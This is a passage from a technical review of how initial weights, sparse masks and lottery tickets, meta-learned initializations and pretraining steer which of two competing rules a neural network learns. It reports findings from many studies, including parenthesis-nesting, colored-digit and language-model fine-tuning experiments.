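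*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) also describes tasks on which the usual bias of networks with rectified linear units toward simple functions is a disadvantage. Replacing those units with ones learned for each dataset improved generalization because the networks learned more complex solutions.

Which rule a preference for simplicity favors can also depend on the amount of training data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats learning as compression, in which the best rule minimizes the number of bits needed to describe both the rule and whatever it leaves unexplained in the labels. Suppose one rule takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.3 bits per example unexplained, while another takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.1. The first gives the shorter total below 4,500 examples, and the second does above that. More data can therefore shift the preference from a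 shortcut, such as recognizing water birds by the water behind them, to a more complex rule that predicts better.

If both rules fit the training data perfectly, more data of the same kind won't change which one is shorter. A designer who wants the network to learn the longer rule therefore has to change something else, such as the initialization, the architecture or the kind of data.

### Depth and weight decay in the parenthesis task

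Li and colleagues trained networks on parenthesis data that could be fit by either counting or nesting. Depth and weight decay had the most influence on which rule the networks learned, more than the starting weights, and the random seeds added further variation.

Of the 66 networks that followed the counting rule on every test string, 61 had one layer, five had three and none had two. All 30 two-layer networks with the strongest weight decay leaned toward the nesting rule. The number of attention heads per layer made no detectable difference. A designer who wanted the nesting rule could therefore have favored it by choosing two layers and strong weight decay, without designing the initial weights.

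Li and colleagues did not vary the scale of the initial weights, so their results can't show whether a 30% difference between layers would have had as strong an effect here as it did in sorting.

As in grokking, networks that learned the nesting rule often did so long after they had become accurate on strings like those in the training data, so a designer should train well past that point before judging an initialization.

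### Predicting the rule from attention patterns

In these experiments, the researchers could test each network on inputs where the rules disagree. In harder cases, a designer may have no such inputs, or no reliable answers for them. Li and colleagues asked whether they could tell which rule a network had learned from its attention on ordinary inputs.

Li and colleagues looked at how the network's attention was spread over a string when it gave its answer. Some attention heads gave the positions that break the nesting rule, such as the third symbol of `())(()`, either all more attention or all less attention than every position that doesn't break it. They called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the relevant strings, and they could check for it using only strings on which the two rules agree.

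Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head later followed the nesting rule on more than half of the test strings where the rules disagree. But only 68% of the networks that did so had such a head. A hierarchical head was therefore strong evidence that a network would mostly follow the nesting rule, but the lack of one was much weaker evidence that it wouldn't.

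The method also worked, though less accurately, on language models that turned English statements into questions. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the model has to move the main verb's "does" to the front, but the training examples also fit a rule of moving the first auxiliary verb, here "doesn't". Li and colleagues examined 79 models that differed essentially only in their random seeds. Of the models with an attention head that focused on the main verb's "does" in ordinary sentences, 76% favored the correct rule on new sentences where the two rules give different questions.

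To check a designed starting point, a designer could first train many networks from ordinary starting points and find an internal pattern that goes with the intended rule, then train networks from the designed one and see whether the pattern appears more often. The check is even simpler in the sorting experiments, where switching off the second layer's attention on lists of 16 numbers shows which algorithm a network has learned without testing it on long lists.

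Before using these checks, someone has to test at least one group of networks on inputs where the rules disagree, to learn what the pattern predicts. The prediction can also change with the network's design or task. In sorting networks with one head per layer, not needing the second layer predicts failure on long lists, but with two heads per layer it doesn't. In minimum-finding networks, not needing the second layer predicts better performance.

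Li and colleagues tested how much accuracy the method loses on unfamiliar designs, scoring it from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect. On randomly chosen networks, the hierarchical-head check scored 0.85, while depth, number of heads and weight decay alone scored 0.95. On networks with a combination of depth and weight decay that the method had not seen, the head check fell to 0.73 and the settings alone fell to 0.54. Networks with a designed initialization probably resemble these unfamiliar networks, since the design is itself a new setting. The head check would then still be useful, but too unreliable to settle the question for a single network.

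A designer also cannot assume that building the pattern into the initial weights would produce the rule. Li and colleagues replaced the attention in trained networks with equal attention to every position. This weakened nesting behavior in networks with one type of hierarchical head, as expected, but strengthened it in networks with another type. Heads of the second type had therefore been weakening the behavior, even though their presence predicted that a network had learned the rule. In the language models, removing the heads that showed the pattern changed almost nothing. The pattern indicates that a network has learned the rule, but it may be a side effect of learning it.

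### Does a design fix the outcome or shift the odds?

Training is extremely sensitive to the network's initial weights. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of an untrained image classifier, changed one very slightly, and trained both on the same images in the same order. Changing a single weight was enough to make the two copies reach different solutions.

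Kwok and colleagues compared the trained copies by moving in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and measuring how far the loss rose along the way. A large rise, called a loss barrier, means the copies lie in separate regions of low loss. The barrier remained after they reordered the hidden units of one copy to match the other as closely as possible. The copies also represented images differently, which suggests they had learned different functions.

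This sensitivity faded quickly. When Kwok and colleagues made the same small change 0.5% of the way through training, it produced a much lower barrier. Raising the learning rate more gradually at the start and using a wider, shallower network also helped, but even together they did not remove the barriers for changes made at initialization. Wider networks may be more stable because they are closer to the lazy regime, in which case widening the network would increase stability but reduce feature learning. Pretrained networks were generally much more stable, though this varied between tasks.

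Even if changing one weight can change the exact solution a network reaches, the kind of solution can still be predictable, so designing a starting point isn't hopeless. A loss barrier between two networks doesn't show that they follow different rules. Two sorting networks could lie in separate regions of low loss and both use the two-stage algorithm. The 100 networks with larger second-layer weights all learned the same algorithm, even though their random starting weights differed by far more than a single weight.

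Making the second layer's weights larger changes the distribution that all the starting weights are drawn from, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky seed. With equal layer scales, a designer could still find a seed that leads to the two-stage algorithm and reuse it. But that seed's success might depend on fine details of the initial weights, so a small change in the training setup could undo it.

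Average accuracy can be misleading when the result of training depends on chance. An average of 60% could mean that every network is mediocre, or that most are excellent and the rest fail. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that small transformers trained on addition split into successful and failing runs when tested on longer numbers. Larger networks had a gradually rising chance of success, but the most common result jumped suddenly from failure to success. Judging a designed initialization therefore requires knowing the share of runs that learn the intended rule, which Gatmiry and colleagues reported.

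Small changes to a model's weights later in training can also affect its predictions. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 77 million weights and slightly changed its weights partway through. After a change at step 2,000, the model's top prediction for the next word differed in 35.7% of cases 200 steps later, although its loss was almost the same. The same change at step 4,000 had far less effect, and the timing of the sensitive period varied with the seed. The study compared individual predictions rather than general rules, and a model might change many of its answers and still follow the same rule. But the results give a reason to check at the end of training whether a model with a designed initialization follows the intended rule, even if that rule appeared early.

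For sorting, the evidence supports a strong shift in the odds, from 26% to near certainty, but only under one training setup and with one order of training data. In the parenthesis networks, data order influenced the choice of rule about as much as the initial weights did, so the next test of the sorting design should vary both.

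## Building structure into the start: sparse subnetworks and meta-learned weights

Gatmiry and colleagues steered their sorting networks with a single number, the scale of one layer's initial weights. Searching for which connections to keep, or for the value of every initial weight, can put far more information into the initialization. Whether the resulting initialization favors the intended rule depends on the data used in the search.

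### Lottery tickets

Pruning a network means setting some of its weights to zero and holding them there. Engineers can often prune more than 90% of a trained network's weights without harming its accuracy. But when they trained the remaining sparse network from new random weights, it learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that the sparse network trained well if they reset its remaining weights to their initial values.

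Their procedure works as follows:

1. Draw random initial weights θ₀ and save a copy.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove a fixed percentage of the weights in each layer, choosing those closest to zero. Record the choice in a mask m, which has a 1 for each weight kept and a 0 for each weight removed.
4. Rewind the remaining weights to their values in θ₀, and train again with the removed weights held at zero.

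The new starting point is m ⊙ θ₀, where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. If θ₀ is (0.3, −0.8, 0.1) and m is (1, 0, 1), the sparse network starts at (0.3, 0, 0.1). Frankle and Carbin got the best results by repeating the last three steps, pruning a little each time. Removing 20% of the remaining weights in each round leaves about 21% of the original weights after seven rounds, since 0.8⁷ is about 0.21.

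"The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" calls the sparse network a winning ticket if it matches the full network's test accuracy without needing more training steps. In a network with 266,000 weights trained on handwritten digits, the ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest loss on held-out data 38% sooner than the full network. The ticket with 13.5% of the weights was about 0.3 percentage points more accurate than the full network.

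To test whether the mask alone was responsible, Frankle and Carbin kept the mask and drew new random weights. With 21% of the weights left, the original ticket reached its lowest held-out loss 2.5 times as fast as the networks with new weights and was half a percentage point more accurate, so the original values mattered. However, moderately pruned small convolutional networks trained on photos kept or improved their accuracy with new random weights, so the mask may also help by itself.

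Rewinding to θ₀ did not work well in larger networks. According to *Subliminal Learning, the Lottery-Ticket Hypothesis*, a post on the Alignment Forum, Frankle and others solved this in 2020 by rewinding the weights to their values at an early training step instead. This fits the later finding by Kwok and colleagues that a tiny change to the weights matters much less shortly after training begins than at initialization. But weights from an early training step already contain some information from the training data, so the ticket is no longer just a subnetwork that happened to start with good random weights.

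### Signs, and masks over untrained weights

New random weights may ruin a ticket partly because about half of them have the opposite sign from the original ones. *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) reports that a sparse trained network's mask and signs, together with its normalization parameters (which adjust the size of signals between layers), can be transferred to any randomly initialized network. After training, the new network could generalize about as well as a full network, even though its initial weights have random sizes. Which weights are kept and what signs they have therefore seem to matter more than their exact sizes.

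Masking can even achieve much of what training does. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), Zhou and colleagues found that some masked networks performed much better than chance before their weights were trained. Finding such a network amounts to learning the mask, as the LessWrong post *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* explains.

Suppose three parallel connections carry the same signal to the same place, with random weights of 0.7, −0.4 and 0.2. Keeping only the first gives a total weight of 0.7, keeping the first two gives 0.3, and keeping all three gives 0.5. The eight possible masks, or choices of which connections to keep, give eight different totals. With 20 connections there are about a million masks, so at least one is likely to give a total very close to any moderate weight that training might have found.

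Ramanujan and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called edge-popup. It gives each connection a score and uses only the highest-scoring connections. Gradient descent adjusts the scores and leaves the weights at their random initial values. In *Multicoated Supermasks Enhance Hidden Networks*, a random network with 101 layers and several overlaid masks matched the accuracy of a normally trained ResNet-50 at classifying photos.

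Researchers call a subnetwork a strong ticket if it works with untrained weights and a weak ticket if its weights still need training. *Double-Scoring* (2026) treats the existence of strong tickets as settled and finding them as the main problem. Its modified version of the edge-popup algorithm finds them reliably, using about as much compute as ordinary training.

Weak tickets take more computation to find. In *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, Arora and Teuscher (2025) call the computation needed for repeated training and rewinding prohibitive, and note that the usual shortcuts, which choose a mask before training, lose accuracy and fail basic sanity checks. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) concludes that lottery tickets have not led to a practical method, and quotes Frankle as saying he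 no longer thinks people should work on them as a research area.

Most of this research aimed for high accuracy on ordinary test data. A winning ticket matches the full network's accuracy, so if the full network learns an unwanted rule, its ticket may learn the same one. *Evaluating Lottery Tickets Under Distributional Shifts* (2019) found that tickets from one source of data keep some of their advantage when trained on another. This result shows that tickets can be reused, but not which of two competing rules they favor.

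### Can a mask select the intended rule?

Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who ran the composition experiments, searched for masks that would favor one rule over another in *Can Subnetwork Structure be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?* They colored images of handwritten digits so that color was correlated with the digit in the training images. A network could therefore classify the training images well by color, but the intended rule was to classify by shape.

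They first trained a full network on these images, and it came to rely on color. They then froze its weights and searched for a mask that selects which weights to keep. Keeping or removing a weight is a binary choice, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so they gave each weight an adjustable probability of being kept. The search found a subnetwork that recognized digits by shape rather than color.

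The mask search used images drawn from the same distribution as the test images, in which color no longer predicted the digit. The search could therefore learn from the data which rule was intended. A mask can make even random weights classify photos, so the search might have built a shape detector out of unrelated parts. The result shows that the biased network contained weights that could implement the intended rule, but not that it had already learned the rule and was suppressing it.

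Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues' next experiment was closer to designing an initialization. They trained the full network, searched for a mask, rewound the remaining weights to their initial values and trained the sparse network again. Their oracle version used extra information about the test images in the search. The ordinary version, modular risk minimization, did not, and they report that it improved OOD accuracy on several tasks.

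Without test images, sparsity might still favor the intended rule. Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues analyzed a linear classifier in which the unwanted feature was spread over many inputs. If there were enough of these inputs, a sparse classifier and an ordinary one did about equally well on data like the training data, but the sparse one did better on OOD data. As with small initial weights in the solvable models, sparsity helps only if the intended rule is the sparse one. If the shape of a digit depended on many inputs and its color on one, sparsity would favor color.

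Their method can also be combined with methods that compare several training environments, such as sets of images in which color predicts the digit to different degrees. Ashok, Devaguptapu and Balasubramanian, in *Learning Modular Structures That Generalize Out-of-Distribution*, also rely on such differences and keep the features that a network reuses across several kinds of training data. Somebody has to collect those data sets separately and make sure that the unwanted rule doesn't work equally well in all of them.

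Other methods use the few training examples that break the unwanted rule, such as a photo of a cat in the desert when most cats in the training photos are indoors. *Training Debiased Subnetworks With Contrastive Weight Pruning* (2023) argues that ordinary pruning leaves an unavoidable gap in generalization on biased data, and that these examples are needed to find a better mask.

A more recent method goes further in using the biased training set alone. De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, start with a conventionally trained network, freeze its weights and learn which units to switch off. Every training example needs a label for the unwanted feature as well as the usual one. Examples that break the link between the two count for more. If there are C classes and a share ρ of the examples follow the link, the weights are

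1/(Cρ) for an example that follows the link, and (C − 1)/(C(1 − ρ)) for one that breaks it

Suppose there are ten digits, 95% of the images of each digit have its usual color, and the unusual colors are equally common. An image with the usual color gets a weight of about 0.105, and one with an unusual color gets a weight of 18, or 171 times as much. Every combination of digit and color then has the same total influence. A second part of the method trains a small classifier to read the color from the network's internal signals, and switches off units to make the color harder to read.

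De Moura Matos and colleagues report that the resulting subnetworks are competitive with the best existing methods without fine-tuning, and can outperform them with it. The method takes little compute because the original weights need no retraining. But if every training image follows the link, ρ is 1 and the second weight requires dividing by zero. The method then has no images that break the link to count more heavily. The parenthesis task of Li and colleagues likewise had no training strings on which its two rules disagreed.

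### Meta-learning: training the starting weights

A mask leaves the remaining initial weights unchanged, but other methods adjust their values. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Theoretically Inspired Neural Initialization Optimization*, automatically tune the scale of each block of initial weights to improve ordinary accuracy. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML; Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) uses many practice tasks to adjust every initial weight individually.

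MAML consists of an inner loop and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the computer copies the current starting weights θ and trains the copy on one task:

θ′ = θ − ε∇L_train(θ)

Here L_train is the loss on the task's training examples and ε is the learning rate. The inner loop usually takes several such steps. In the outer loop, the computer measures the trained copy's loss on other examples of the same task, L_test, and changes the original starting weights to reduce it:

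θ ← θ − η∇_θ L_test(θ′)

Here η is the outer learning rate, and the gradient is of the final loss with respect to the copy's starting weights. The computer then discards the copy and repeats both loops with another task.

In the two-weight model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, training on the input (1, 1) never changes the difference between the weights, but the outer loop can set that difference in the initialization. Suppose the first weight should be 2 more than the second in every task in a family, as in y = 3x₁ + x₂ and y = 5x₁ + 3x₂. Each task has one training example with input (1, 1) and one test example with input (1, −1), for which the correct output is always 2.

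Starting from weights (0, 0), the inner loop fits the training example but ends with two equal weights, so the model predicts 0 on the test example. With squared error and an outer learning rate of 0.1, the first outer step moves the starting weights to (0.4, −0.4), and further steps bring them close to (1, −1). Training from (1, −1) on the input (1, 1) with a target of 4 ends at (3, 1), which is exactly the first rule, because the starting weights supply the information that the single training example lacks.

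If the two inputs had also been equal in the test examples, every trained copy would have predicted their outputs correctly. The outer loss would have been zero from the beginning, so the starting weights would have stayed at (0, 0). The outer loop can build in a preference only if the practice tasks contain test examples on which the intended rule and its competitors give different outputs.

### Giving a network a preference for simple rules

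In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) used MAML to give a network a preference they had specified in advance. They and others had shown in 2020 that meta-learned initial weights could give a network chosen linguistic biases. The 2025 paper defined the bias more systematically and also tested it on English.

The experiments used formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. One rule might allow one or more copies of AB, so the language would include AB, ABAB and ABABAB. Another might require an A, then one or more Cs, then either F or B. Each rule combines a few basic operations, including repetition and synchrony, which makes separate parts of a string match.

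The preference came from a Bayesian model by Yang and Piantadosi. Such a model starts with a prior, which gives each possible rule a probability before any data arrives, and updates these probabilities as strings come in. Yang and Piantadosi's prior gives higher probability to rules that combine fewer operations. McCoy and Griffiths drew languages at random from this prior and used them as practice tasks for MAML, so simple languages came up most often. The network was an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward. McCoy and Griffiths also tried transformers, but the method worked less well.

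After 25,000 practice tasks, the researchers trained the network on 56 test languages that, according to the 2023 version of the paper, were not in the practice set. It learned from about as few examples as the Bayesian model. A network with the same design but random initial weights needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian model to reach a given score. The meta-learned network took at most five minutes per language, while the Bayesian model took between one minute and seven days.

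McCoy and Griffiths tested whether the meta-learned starting weights contained the particular preference they wanted or only helped with many kinds of rules. They repeated the meta-learning with either repetition or synchrony removed from the practice languages. On eight test languages that required repetition but not synchrony, only the network without practice in repetition did much worse. On eight that required both, each network did much worse than one that had practiced everything. By choosing the practice tasks, they could control which rules the network learned easily.

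The effects on English were smaller and harder to control. McCoy and Griffiths trained their networks on 8.6 million words that parents had spoken to children. The meta-learned start lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a network predicts the next word, from 19.75 to 19.66. The benefit was sometimes larger with less text. In the 2023 version, small networks trained on a thirty-second of the words had a perplexity of 51.2 with the meta-learned start and 57.4 without it.

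The meta-learned networks also tended to do better on sentences with many nested phrases, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue." As the researchers expected, removing repetition from the practice languages reduced this benefit on average. Removing synchrony also reduced it, which they had not expected.

McCoy and Griffiths wrongly predicted that practice with synchrony would strengthen priming, which is when a network predicts a sentence better because the same sentence came just before it. They expected this because synchrony can make one part of a string repeat another. The meta-learned networks showed more priming than ordinary ones, but the network that had never practiced synchrony showed just as much. McCoy and Griffiths concluded that their method reliably gives a network the chosen bias on tasks like the practice tasks, but that its effects are less predictable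 elsewhere.

Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024), in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, used the same approach to help networks learn concepts from a few examples. Hu and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method called pre-pretraining, which trains language models directly on formal languages before training them on natural language. This method has no outer loop, so it doesn't directly reward initial weights that make new languages easy to learn, and it is much closer to ordinary pretraining. McCoy and Griffiths had found that pretraining did not work well for their own purpose, though they wanted to reproduce a particular bias rather than improve language learning in general.

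### A lasting preference or a head start?

In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (August 2026), Tarshish and colleagues dispute that the network acquired a Bayesian prior at all. They point out that a prior affects learning throughout, because a Bayesian model weighs the probability of each rule against its fit to the data. MAML changes only the initial weights. The network then minimizes the usual loss, which does not favor simple rules.

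In the two-weight model, suppose the weights should differ by 2 in half the practice tasks and by 6 in the other half. MAML would learn a starting point where they differ by 4, which is wrong for every task. A prior could instead assign a probability of one half to each of 2 and 6, and zero to 4.

In that model, training never erases the information in the initialization. Nothing guarantees this for the networks of McCoy and Griffiths. McCoy and Griffiths trained them on each test language only briefly, for 6 to 15 passes through the data in the cases that Well and colleagues examined. When Well and colleagues extended training to 55 passes, the loss on new strings gradually rose while the training loss fell, most clearly in languages with many different valid strings.

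The networks looked better on languages where a few strings made up most of the test set. In one such language, almost 96% of a million test strings were "a" or "aa". Both were in the training set, so a network could get most of the test right by memorizing them.

The loss helps explain why longer training hurts. In any finite set of strings, some strings are more common than the true rule predicts, and others are missing. A network that reproduces these accidents has a slightly lower training loss than one that follows the true rule exactly, so training can pull a network away from the rule even if it starts nearby.

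Well and colleagues also criticized the original test, which covered only the 25 most common strings of each language. They trained one of the published networks on a language in which each string has n As followed by n Bs. The probability of a string falls by a third each time n rises by 1, so only about one string in 25,000 has an n above 25. A network can get a perfect score on the test even if it is wrong on all of these longer strings.

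The longer test asked whether the network correctly predicted where each string should end, for n up to 1,000:

| Training strings | Largest n in training | Score on the 25 most common strings | Largest n with the correct ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.68 | 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.84 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 1 | 42 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 1 | 45 |

The network had not learned the exact rule, which the Bayesian model had learned from 1,000 strings and could apply at any length. Well and colleagues note that the LSTM design can represent this rule. Some results in the table do favor meta-learning. After training on ten strings, none with more than four As, the network could still predict the right ending for a string with 51. Ten strings could hardly have taught it to count that far, so the starting weights probably helped a good deal. Running the same test on a network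 with random initial weights would show how much they helped, but Well and colleagues did not do this.

More data barely improved the result, and the network trained on 100,000 strings did slightly worse than the one trained on ten. This may be because the starting weights contained an approximate counter, which the network used but training never made exact. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz argued in 2025 that this kind of meta-learning gives networks useful neural mechanisms rather than Bayesian priors. A ready-made counter would help with any language that involves counting, even if its rule isn't the simplest one that fits the strings.

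A second comment, *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, disputes that the English simulations show rapid language learning, and the small improvement in perplexity gives this objection some support. The two comments question how exact the learned rules were and how long the benefit lasted. Neither undermines the comparison between practice sets, in which removing an operation made the languages that needed it harder to learn. That comparison is the best evidence that the designers had controlled what the starting weights contained.

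Stopping training early can preserve the benefit, and developers often stop when the loss on held-out data starts to rise. But that loss would not rise if the network switched to an unwanted rule that fit the held-out data equally well.

### What the designer needs beforehand

All the methods that favored a particular rule used some information that distinguished it from its competitors:

| Method | What the search produces | What distinguishes the intended rule |
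|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues, oracle version | A mask over the initial weights | Information about the test images, in which color no longer predicts the digit |
| Ashok and colleagues | A choice of features to preserve | Several kinds of training data |
| De Moura Matos and colleagues | A mask over trained units | A label for the unwanted feature on every example, and some examples that break the link |
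| McCoy and Griffiths | A value for every initial weight | Practice languages with known rules |

If a designer has examples from the task itself on which the rules give different answers, adding them to the training data may be easier. Training on enough correctly labeled digits in unusual colors directly encourages the use of shape, whatever the network's starting weights. A mask can still be worthwhile when retraining is expensive or a smaller network is useful anyway, but the designer still needs those examples.

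Meta-learning instead requires the designer to know the right answers on the practice tasks but not on the final one, because the preference is supposed to carry over. McCoy and Griffiths never had to give their network the rule of a test language, but they did have to describe the whole family of rules precisely enough to generate thousands of examples. Their results on priming show that a preference can have unexpected effects outside that family.

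None of these experiments used a final task in which two known rules fit every training example equally well. The parentheses task from Li and colleagues would be suitable. Researchers could meta-train networks on other pairs of symbols, with practice tests that require nesting, and then train them on the ambiguous parentheses. They could count how many networks learned to nest, both when the networks first fit the data and much later, to see whether the preference for nesting carried over and whether it survived further training.

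## Fine-tuning experiments: what pretrained weights lead a network to learn next

McCoy and Griffiths chose their practice tasks to give a network a particular preference. Ordinary pretraining also affects what a network learns next, though developers usually choose its data and settings for other reasons. For a simple kind of network, researchers have worked out exactly what preferences pretraining creates and how they depend on the weights before pretraining.

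### A separate penalty for each feature

In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita and colleagues study diagonal linear networks, the two-layer models from the theory section in which each input has its own path to the output. They pretrain the network on a first task, which gives each input a coefficient b_i. They then keep the first-layer weights, set every output weight to the same value r, and balance the positive and negative paths so that the network's output is zero again. Finally, they train the network on a second task until it fits the training data perfectly.

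The penalty has the same form as in the theory section, but the starting value of u² + v², where u and v are the weights of the two layers, now differs from input to input. If C_i is its value for input i when fine-tuning begins, fine-tuning reaches the perfect fit with the smallest value of

Σ_i C_i·p(β_i/C_i), where p(z) = 1 − √(1 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z)

Here β_i is the new coefficient for input i. The larger C_i is, the lower the penalty on that coefficient. Anguita and colleagues derived a formula for C_i, which becomes the following when written in terms of each layer's weights:

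C_i = 2u²(1 + √(1 + (b_i/c)²)) + r²

In this formula, u and v are the weights before pretraining, and c = u² + v² is their overall scale. If pretraining did not use an input, b_i is 0 and C_i reduces to 4u² + r². If pretraining did use it and the initial weights were small, C_i is about 2|b_i|·u²/(u² + v²) + r². Pretraining therefore lowers the penalty on the inputs it used, and lowers it more when the first layer had a larger share of the initial weights.

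In this model, the relative scale of the layers doesn't affect which solution pretraining reaches if c stays the same, but it can change what the network learns in fine-tuning.

### Four fine-tuning regimes

Suppose pretraining learned a rule that uses the first two of three inputs equally, so b = (1, 1, 0), from initial weights with c = 0.001. Fine-tuning has a single example with input (1, 2, 3) and target 2. A new network with the same small starting scale and no pretraining would rely mostly on the third input, which is the largest, and end near (0.01, 0.06, 0.63). For the pretrained network, the formulas give these solutions:

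| First layer's initial weights, relative to the second's | Output weights after the reset | Solution | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0 | (0.39, 0.80, 0.00) | Lazy, dependent on pretraining |
| One tenth | 0 | (0.09, 0.93, 0.02) | Rich, dependent on pretraining |
| One millionth | 0 | (0.00, 0.00, 0.66) | Rich, independent of pretraining |
| Equal | 10 | (0.14, 0.29, 0.43) | Lazy, independent of pretraining |

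With larger first-layer weights, the network uses both old inputs and ignores the new one. With smaller first-layer weights, it still ignores the new input but relies mainly on the more useful of the two old ones, so it both reuses and refines its features. If the first-layer weights are extremely small, or the new output weights are large, pretraining has almost no influence on the solution.

Anguita and colleagues proved that no setting gives both the strongest preference for sparse solutions and the strongest dependence on pretraining. The penalty favors sparse solutions when C_i is much smaller than the final coefficient, but it then depends on C_i only logarithmically. The regime that both reuses and refines features is a compromise between these two properties.

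The best compromise depends on how the two tasks are related. In simulations, the pretraining task used about 10% of the 5,000 inputs. When the fine-tuning task used those same inputs, the lazy regime that depends on pretraining worked best. When it used only a tenth of the pretraining inputs, smaller first-layer weights worked better. When it used entirely different inputs, the network did best if pretraining had little influence. Smaller first-layer weights could also help when pretraining had too little data to learn its own task well, because fine-tuning could then correct the errors.

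### Tests on image classifiers and transformers

Anguita and colleagues tested whether the same settings matter in ordinary networks. They pretrained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on 98 of the 100 classes in a set of small photos, then fine-tuned it to tell the other two apart. They repeated this for dozens of random pairs of held-out classes. Shrinking the initial weights of the first layer and of the first three of the network's four stages improved accuracy after fine-tuning, while enlarging all the initial weights reduced it. Shrinking the final layer after pretraining helped when the fine-tuning set was of intermediate size.

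Smaller early weights still helped when pretraining used 60 classes and fine-tuning used 40, when the optimizer changed, and when fine-tuning used photos of house numbers. Fine-tuning also reduced the number of dimensions in the network's final representation, and nearly all the remaining dimensions came from pretraining. This fits the regime in which a network reuses and refines its features.

But some of the improvement may have come from the early layers learning faster. ResNets use batch normalization, which rescales signals inside the network. Shrinking the weights just before batch normalization barely changes the network's output, but it makes each training step larger relative to those weights. The results for different weight sizes also did not always follow the expected order, though these reversals were not statistically significant.

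The transformer experiment used modular arithmetic. A network with one hidden layer trained for a million steps on addition and multiplication modulo 33, 145 and 194. It then trained for 32,000 steps on each of nine moduli: those three, three others that shared their prime factors (55, 87 and 97), and three that did not (49, 127 and 169). Over 25 seeds per setting, smaller initial embeddings generally led to lower error. Moduli with only new prime factors were noticeably harder, as one would expect if the network was reusing features. (The paper describes the fine-tuning task as addition in one place and multiplication in another.)

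All these tests measured how well a network learned a new task by evaluating it on new examples of the same kind. The results support the claim that initial weights can affect learning even after long pretraining, but they don't show that a designer can use those weights to select which of two competing rules a network learns.

### Linguistic rules and surface cues

Experiments on language models tested competing rules directly, although they varied the pretraining rather than the weights it started from. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa on sentences that could be classified by either a linguistic rule or a surface cue. In one task, every sentence in the first class had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while sentences in the second class had neither property. Test sentences had only one of the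 two properties, which showed which one the model was using.

They paired four linguistic features with five surface cues to make 20 such tasks. They pretrained their own models on one million to one billion words, and also tested the published RoBERTa-base, which had seen about 30 billion. Their own models mostly relied on the surface cues. RoBERTa-base often relied on the linguistic features, but still relied on the surface cues much of the time.

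The smaller models had usually learned the linguistic features. When only the linguistic feature predicted the label, most of them learned the task almost perfectly, though models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words had trouble with two of the four features. Learning to represent a feature therefore took much less pretraining than learning to prefer it. RoBERTa-base's pretraining data also included news and web pages, while the other models' data included only books and Wikipedia, so the amount of text may not fully explain the difference.

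Warstadt and colleagues then replaced a small share of the training sentences with ones that followed the linguistic rule and contradicted the surface cue. Models pretrained on a billion words mostly switched to the linguistic rule when this share rose from 0.1% to 0.3%. Models pretrained on 10 or 100 million words switched between 0.3% and 1%, and models pretrained on one million words never fully switched. In one task, RoBERTa-base needed only 10 such sentences among 10,000 to switch.

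Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, asked whether they could predict how much contradicting evidence a model would need. They measured each feature's extractability, meaning how easily a model learns to detect it. They trained a classifier on growing blocks of data and added up the bits needed to encode the labels of each new block. A feature that the classifier learns quickly and accurately takes few bits. The ratio of the surface cue's bits to the linguistic feature's bits is therefore higher when the linguistic feature is relatively easy to extract.

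They fine-tuned several models on 20 pairs of features. For each pair, they found the smallest share of training examples that had to contradict the surface cue for the model to use the linguistic feature almost perfectly. This share tended to be smaller when the ratio was higher, with rank correlations of −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the linguistic feature was the easier one, models learned to use it even if no training example contradicted the surface cue.

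Extractability resembles C_i in the linear model, since pretraining makes some features easier to use than others. A designer could measure it in several pretrained models and start from the one in which the intended feature is easiest to extract. However, measuring it requires labeled examples in which the surface cue appears without the intended feature, and a designer could train on those instead, as with the masks. Lovering and colleagues also note that they did not change extractability directly, so they had not shown that it causes the preference.

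Later studies found similar preferences in other settings. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) tested networks that had learned both an easy and a hard feature. Classifiers trained on these networks' representations relied more on the easy feature when both were equally useful, and this bias grew as both features became more predictive. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) found a similar preference for easily extracted features in language models fine-tuned with rewards.

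Pretraining can also make the intended feature harder to use. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found that networks suppress features they do not need for their current task, sometimes even features that predict the labels perfectly. So longer or more successful pretraining does not always provide a better starting point.

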